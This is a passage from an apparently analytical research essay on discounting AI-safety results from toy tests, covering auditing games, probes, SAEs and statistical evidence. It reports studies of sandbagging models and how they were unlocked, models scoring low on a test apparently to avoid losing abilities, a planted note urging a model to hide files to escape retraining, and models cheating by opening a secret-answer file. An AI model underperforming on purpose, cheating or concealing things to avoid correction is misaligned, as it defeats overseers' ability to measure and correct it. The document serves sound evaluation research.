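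The test should also have several levels of difficulty, because a single level can't show whether a method's margin grows or shrinks as difficulty increases. In *Pando*, for example, the benefit of gradients was largest for rules of medium complexity. Researchers can check that the levels get harder by confirming that the baseline's score falls at each one. They also need to know what makes each level harder. METR's clues were informative because the harder ones required more written calculation, which was the subject of the claim. Making the clues longer or vaguer would also have lowered scores, but for a reason unrelated to the claim.

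### Labels and confounds

Each example needs a correct label, established independently of the method under test. Otherwise a detector can score well by repeating the labeller's mistake, such as labelling role-play as deception. The best check is a second source of evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, a password restored the sandbagging models' performance, which confirmed that they had been underperforming.

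Even a correctly recorded behaviour may have an innocent explanation. Gerson and Aditya, who have built more than 20 environments for investigating why models misbehave, give an example involving DeepSeek's R1. The model was about to take an arithmetic test, and a document stated that if it scored above 50%, it would lose abilities instead of being deployed. R1 could get nearly everything right, but it scored 50% or less about 60% of the time, which looks like self-preservation.

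But the instructions also contained the sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", and in its written reasoning R1 often concluded that the user wanted a low score. After the researchers removed this sentence and moved the description of the consequences to a changelog at the end of a longer document, failures that looked deliberate fell to 4.2%. In OpenAI's o3, the same kind of change reduced them from 31.6% to zero.

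Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the behaviour. That may be slightly too strong, because the edits also made the threat easier to overlook. Still, a researcher using the original transcripts to test a detector of self-preservation would have mislabelled many of them. Researchers can check for this problem by changing one suspected cause at a time and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

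Another confound is a hint that suggests both the bad action and a reason for it. In one environment, a note from an earlier copy of the model warned that reporting certain files would lead to retraining and told the model to leave them out. If the model complies, nobody can tell whether it is trying to avoid retraining or just following the note.

### Innocent models and blind investigators

An auditing test needs harmless models, because a tool that flags every model will catch every guilty one. Some of the harmless models should have odd but innocent habits, like those that led the auditors in the UK game to accuse all three harmless models at first. The test also needs more than three harmless models, because a tool with a false alarm rate of 63% would still flag none of the three about 5% of the time. With 30 harmless models, a tool would need a false alarm rate of about 10% or lower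 to have the same chance of flagging none.

Investigators in a small test should not know what they are looking for. In AuditBench, evidence that seemed clear to a judge who knew the answer often failed to help an agent who did not. Researchers can check whether a tool helps by giving some investigators its output from the wrong model. If those investigators do just as well as the others, the tool's information about the right model does not explain the others' success.

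The people or agents who develop a method also must not know the test answers. A rule against looking at the answers is not enough if they can make unlimited submissions, as the Claude agents showed. Chen and colleagues had the operating system block access to the hidden benchmark.

### Realistic training and unrelated environments

How a model acquired a behaviour affects how easy the behaviour is to find. Activation oracles did much worse when Szablewski and colleagues had built the behaviour into a normal training stage. A better test therefore uses a behaviour that the model learns among many others, from data resembling a developer's own. Researchers can check whether a test meets this standard by looking for a trace of the behaviour in the model's activations on unrelated text, and by comparing the model's ordinary conversation with the original model's.

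Variety in training can also change which behaviour a model learns. Suppose one habit raises the score by 10 points in a single environment and does nothing elsewhere, while another raises it by 3 points everywhere. Training in that one environment favours the specialised habit. If training is spread evenly over five environments, the specialised habit raises the average score by only 2 points, so training favours the general one. This may be why agents that optimised a single benchmark produced fixes that did not generalise. For the same reason, an organism trained in one narrow setting may have a different kind of trait from a model trained on thousands of tasks. A general habit need not be a good one, since working out what the grader rewards could raise the score everywhere.

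Variety matters in testing for a statistical reason too. Suppose a method's true success rate varies between environments with standard deviation $\sigma_e$, and individual runs within an environment vary with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. With $k$ environments and $n$ runs in each, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_e^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{kn}} .$$

Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e = 15$ points between environments and $\sigma_r = 50$ points between runs in the same environment. Splitting 200 runs across two environments gives an error of 11 points, while splitting them across ten gives 6. More runs in the same two environments cannot reduce the error below 10.6 points.

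The formula assumes that the environments are unrelated, but they can be related even if they have different names or sources. One check is to fit a trivial baseline in one environment and test it in the others. If it still does well, the environments probably share a quirk.

### Realism against known answers

Meeting all these requirements takes a lot of computing and labour. *DataDecide* took about 820,000 hours on high-end chips, and investigating five models in the final round of the UK auditing game took 240 person-hours. Every new environment also needs its own baselines, labels and controls, so running more trials in an existing environment is usually the easiest way to add data and the least informative.

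The harder conflict is between making a test realistic and knowing its correct answer. Gerson and Aditya find that current models rarely misbehave consistently unless the situation is somewhat contrived. Researchers can plant a behaviour so that they know it is there, but this may make it unnaturally easy or hard to find. If they instead study behaviour that arises on its own, they may not know its cause.

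Two of the environments that Gerson and Aditya built show the difficulty. In a guessing game, some models cheat by opening the file that contains the secret number. The cheating is easy to verify, but the program's code reveals where the file is. A sensible examiner would not allow that, so a model may think that opening the file is part of the puzzle. In a second, much more realistic environment, a model drafting an email to investors discovers that the company has not told them its product is used for mass surveillance. But when a model tells the investors, the most likely reason is simply that its developer trained it to be honest.

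In both environments, the record shows what the model did but not why. The conflict is fairly mild for methods that detect actions, because even in realistic use researchers can find out whether a model opened a file or falsely claimed to have run some code. It is severe for methods meant to detect motives such as strategic deception, because researchers can seldom label a realistic case with certainty.

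Gerson and Aditya prefer environments where several explanations are plausible, because they want to practise investigating. That makes sense for training investigators, but a test that grades a method needs a known answer. Changing one cue at a time can provide part of that answer by showing which cues the behaviour depends on. Altering a small part of a realistic training run is another compromise, although few people outside the large developers have the data and money to do it.

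Researchers can also use both kinds of test. They could rank methods on planted behaviours, which provide many cases whose labels are certain, and then check the ranking on a few natural cases that someone has verified by other means. Decision accuracy would show how well the two rankings agree, but only with enough methods. Five methods make ten pairs, and two random rankings agree on at least eight of them about 12% of the time, so a decision accuracy of 80% could easily be luck.

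## How far should a claim tested only on toys be discounted?

How far to discount a claim depends on how often a method that fails at scale would get the same result in the toy environment. Readers can usually estimate this roughly from the paper and a few related ones.

### A procedure for reading a paper

1. State what the claim says about scale, and replace the headline score with the margin over the strongest cheap baseline.
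2. Look for a shortcut that could have produced the margin.
3. Check whether the margin holds as the task gets harder.
4. Count independent environments. Datasets on which the same shortcut would work count as one.
5. Estimate how likely the result is if the claim is true and if it is false, then update by the likelihood ratio.

A method's margin over a simple baseline should be interpreted carefully when the baseline already scores close to 100%. If a probe scores 99% and a word counter scores 96%, the probe makes 75% fewer errors, but on a test with 200 questions the difference is only six questions.

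Counting environments matters because papers often report many similar datasets. Suppose a method that fails at scale has a chance $\rho$ of relying on a shortcut that works on every dataset of one kind, and otherwise passes each dataset with probability $q$. Its chance of passing all $n$ datasets is

$$\rho + (1 - \rho)\,q^n .$$

Let $\rho = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, and suppose that methods that work at scale always pass. The likelihood ratio is then 2.7 after one dataset and 3.3 after two from the same environment. More datasets from that environment cannot raise it above $1/\rho$, which is also about 3.3. One dataset from each of two unrelated environments gives $2.7^2$, or 7.3. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) similarly argues that adding benchmarks of the same kind increases the volume of evidence but not its level.

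Whether a test counts as independent depends on the claim. When Chen and colleagues chose hidden benchmarks for their agents' fixes, they changed the scenario, the subject or the format but kept the mechanism behind the failure. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, because a fix for one may not work on the other. A claim about deception in general therefore needs tests of several mechanisms.

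### A probe with 98% accuracy

The claim is that a probe on a chatbot's activations detects harmful prompts with 98% accuracy. At scale, this would mean that the probe catches most harmful prompts in real traffic, whatever their source.

On the question lists that Wang and colleagues used, a word counter mostly scored above 95%, so the probe's margin over it was usually less than five points. Phrasing and alarming words are both plausible shortcuts. All the test questions came from the same lists as the training questions, so they count as one environment.

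Suppose 98% of probes that work in real traffic would score this well on the toy task, and so would 90% of probes that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.09, so a reader who was 30% confident that the probe works in real traffic should move to 32%.

The same reader may then learn that these probes caught at most 43% of harmful requests from unseen collections. If 10% of probes that work would do that badly, and 60% of probes that don't, the reader's belief that these probes work falls to about 7%. This result applies to probes trained on such lists, and is much weaker evidence about a probe trained on harder examples, like Google's.

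### An SAE that explains 71% of the variance

When someone claims that an SAE has found a model's features because it explains 71% of the variance in the model's activations, we should discount the inference but not the 71%, which is a measurement.

In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, all four designs reached about this score, whether they recovered nearly half of the true features or fewer than a tenth. On Gemma, even an SAE with partly random directions scored higher.

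There is no margin here to track on a harder task. If 95% of SAEs that had found the model's features would score this well, and 95% of SAEs that hadn't would too, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that this SAE found them stays at 30%.

### One demonstration against sandbagging

The claim is that training a model on one correct demonstration of a test stops it from sandbagging on that test. For the claim to hold at scale, the training would have to work on a capable model that underperforms for its own reasons.

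Taylor and colleagues found that one demonstration restored full performance in the auditing game's two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, while two other treatments did much worse. Training the models to stop refusing requests mostly lowered their scores. Even with the best noise level the researchers picked, adding random noise to the weights raised accuracy by an average of about 9% where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they were not.

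Some of the gain may come from learning, since performance rose above the level that the models' passwords restored. The auditors also trained for many passes over the demonstration and kept the version that scored best on the test, which slightly inflates any model's score.

A more serious possibility is that the models' locks were unusually easy to break. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied eleven other models trained to underperform without a password. It measured how far each model's activations lay along one direction at each of a few layers. In one model, this coordinate was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked, and accuracy jumped about 60% of the way between them. Setting the coordinates to their unlocked values recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy across the eleven models.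 If such a simple edit can unlock a model, many kinds of training might too.

The claim about the demonstration method still deserves more weight than the other two, because other methods failed on the same models, which their builders had designed to defeat the auditors. If several reasonable methods fail a test, it is probably not so easy that any method would pass. The demonstration method had also worked on the simpler models of the trial game, so it kept working after at least one increase in difficulty.

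However, there are few environments, and Cedar and Oak share a base model, a team of builders and a kind of lock. Le and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning also restored their eleven models, which came from three families and had up to 32 billion parameters. But those models had the same kind of lock too. They also found that sandbagging used a different direction depending on whether it was induced by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which suggests that a good second environment would induce the behaviour in a different way.

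Newer test models may be harder to unlock. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained a model to keep withholding answers even after further training, and partly succeeded. But they tried to unlock it with unrelated text or with answers from a weaker model that usually got the hard problems wrong. A correct demonstration might have worked better, so their result weakens the claim but doesn't refute it.

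Suppose 90% of training methods that work on real sandbagging would restore both Cedar and Oak, and 35% of those that don't would too. A method that works is then about 2.6 times as likely to restore both, so seeing a method do this raises the probability that it works on real sandbagging from 30% to 52%.

### How much depends on the numbers

Nobody has measured these pass rates. They are judgements, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. The ranges below come from varying the pass rate assumed for a false claim.

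| Toy result | Pass rate if the claim is true | Pass rate if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores 98% | 98% | 90% (70–98%) | 1.1 (1.0–1.4) | 32% (30–38%) |
| SAE explains 71% of variance | 95% | 95% (80–100%) | 1.0 (0.95–1.2) | 30% (29–34%) |
| One demonstration restores both sandbaggers | 90% | 35% (15–70%) | 2.6 (1.3–6.0) | 52% (36–72%) |

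A reader who took each result at face value might assume that only 10% of failing methods would pass the toy test, and would end up about 80% confident in each of the three claims. Compared with that reading, the probe and SAE results lose almost all their weight as evidence, and the demonstration method loses a little over half of the rise in confidence.

No plausible choice of assumptions justifies much confidence in the probe or the SAE. The demonstration method is much more sensitive to that choice, because its ratio depends on how closely a password lock resembles real sandbagging, which nobody knows. The result also depends on initial confidence. With a ratio of 2.6, someone who began at 10% would end at 22%, and someone who began at 60% would end at 79%.

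Counting every model as an independent success would hide this uncertainty. Thirteen successes with a likelihood ratio of 2.6 each would raise a reader's confidence from 30% to above 99.99%, even though all thirteen models had the same kind of lock.

### When failure counts for more than success

Researchers often treat failure on a toy as more informative than success. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in their simplified setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing real models. Korznikov and colleagues note that three of four SAE designs failed on independent features, and argue that more realistic data would be harder.

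This argument holds only if the toy is easier than the real setting in every way that matters to the method. In that case, a method that works at scale will almost always pass the toy test. Suppose we are initially 30% confident that a method works at scale. If 2% of working methods and 15% of non-working methods fail the toy test, a failure lowers our confidence to 5%. But if the toy is harder in some way, those rates might be 20% and 30%, and a failure lowers our confidence only to 22%.

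The synthetic SAE test may be harder than a real model in one respect, which is crowding. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. When $k$ features of similar strength are active, the others disturb the reading of any one of them by roughly

$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

times its strength. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, this is 0.45. In the Gemma layer, with 2,304 dimensions and 160 active features (a setting that Korznikov and colleagues often used), it would be 0.26. Real features may not point in random directions, and nobody knows how many are active. TopK's near-perfect recovery of equally common features also proves that the task was possible, so the other designs' failures still count against them.

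The premise can fail in other ways. Finke and colleagues point out that if a test model lacks an ability, failure to draw it out is weak evidence about the technique. Planting a behaviour can also damage a model, as it did in some of the *Pando* models, where the logit lens tended to work better after retraining. METR's easy clues left out the written calculation that makes reasoning useful to a monitor.

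A failure also counts mainly against the version of the method tested. A 2025 study that added a direction to the activations concluded that steering could not unlock password-locked models. Le and colleagues instead set the coordinate to its unlocked value, which recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the lost accuracy on three of that study's own models. The value chosen also matters. In the model with values of −28 and +68, setting the coordinate to zero recovered only 26%, because zero was still short of the point where accuracy jumped.

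### What makes a baseline fair

A baseline is fair if it has the same information, budget and tuning as the new method and would be available in the real setting. Zhong and colleagues gave every language-model evaluator the same instructions and the same ten decisions, so only the extra evidence differed. The ranking of methods stayed stable when they varied the number of decisions from 3 to 50.

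When the claim is about controlling a chatbot, it is fair to compare steering with prompting, even though developers train chatbots to follow prompts. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) criticises comparing interpretability methods only with each other as "grading on a curve", and recommends prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. If the claim is that a direction represents a concept, a random direction of the same length is a better comparison.

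How well prompting works in auditing depends on how readily the model explains itself, so a fair test uses a model about as uncooperative as the real target.

A method that does worse than the baseline on average can also be valuable if it catches cases the baseline misses. Suppose a plain prompt catches 90 of 100 attacks and a probe catches 60, including eight of the ten that the prompt missed. Using both catches 98. Researchers should report how many of the baseline's misses the new method catches and how many false alarms it adds. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and they do so independently, using both nearly doubles the false alarms.

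### Does discounting bury early work?

Some useful ideas began in very small models. One is the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. Barez and colleagues describe how it works in a two-layer model. Given A B C A B, a component in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. The induction head uses that information to find the position and predict C. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but the principle is the same. Orgad and colleagues credit the induction head with influencing the design of Mamba, a later type of language model.

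If researchers had to show results at scale before publishing, this work might never have appeared. Orgad and colleagues accept the case for curiosity-driven research, since nobody can tell in advance which techniques will become useful, and they do not ask all work to have immediate applications.

The discount proposed here lowers confidence that a method will work at scale, but even low confidence can justify more research. If a working detector would be worth 100 times the cost of a harder test that reliably identifies it, the test is worth running even at a 5% chance that the detector works. A developer deciding whether to replace another safeguard with the detector needs a probability far higher than 5%, or even 32%. The objection to discounting toy results is therefore strong for decisions about what to publish or fund, but weak for decisions about what to deploy.

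### What reporting standards would require

Several proposals from 2026 would make these estimates easier, although most cover only interpretability. Barez and colleagues propose that researchers define the model and behaviour they are studying, name their baselines, repeat the analysis with different random seeds and settings, and report failures as well as successes. Researchers would also measure whether the method credits the right components, how much of the behaviour it explains, how stable the result is, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation.

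To test causation, researchers can switch off a component and calculate

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component switched off}}{\text{normal performance}} .$$

If switching off the components being tested lowers performance from 80% to 20%, their necessity score is 0.75, the fraction of performance lost. Barez and colleagues also require a comparison with random components of the same size. If switching off the random components lowers performance to 30%, they score 0.63, and most of the apparent effect is general damage. An SAE paper that followed the whole protocol could not rely on explained variance to support its claims.

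*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires claims to be falsifiable, hold on new data and predict future failures. It gives the example of a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors in this data might represent either "doctor" or "male", and only examples of female doctors or men who aren't doctors can show which.

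Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. These scores depend on choices that researchers often don't report, such as whether the method compares an image with a blank one or an average one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers AI evaluations in general and includes guidance on which interpretations of a result are valid. Under that guidance, a report on the harmful-prompt probe would state that 98% is not a detection rate for real traffic.

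Checklists have drawbacks. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their full protocol may require too many resources for large studies and that some of its thresholds may be arbitrary. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend testing on random models or scrambled labels and reporting results on the full dataset or random samples of it. They cite reporting rules for gene-activity experiments and a system for grading medical evidence as precedents. But they want guidelines to remain open to revision, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

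The five steps that Barez and colleagues propose leave out how the margin changes with difficulty and how many tasks the researchers tried before choosing which to report. A reader needs both to decide how far to discount a claim tested only on toys.
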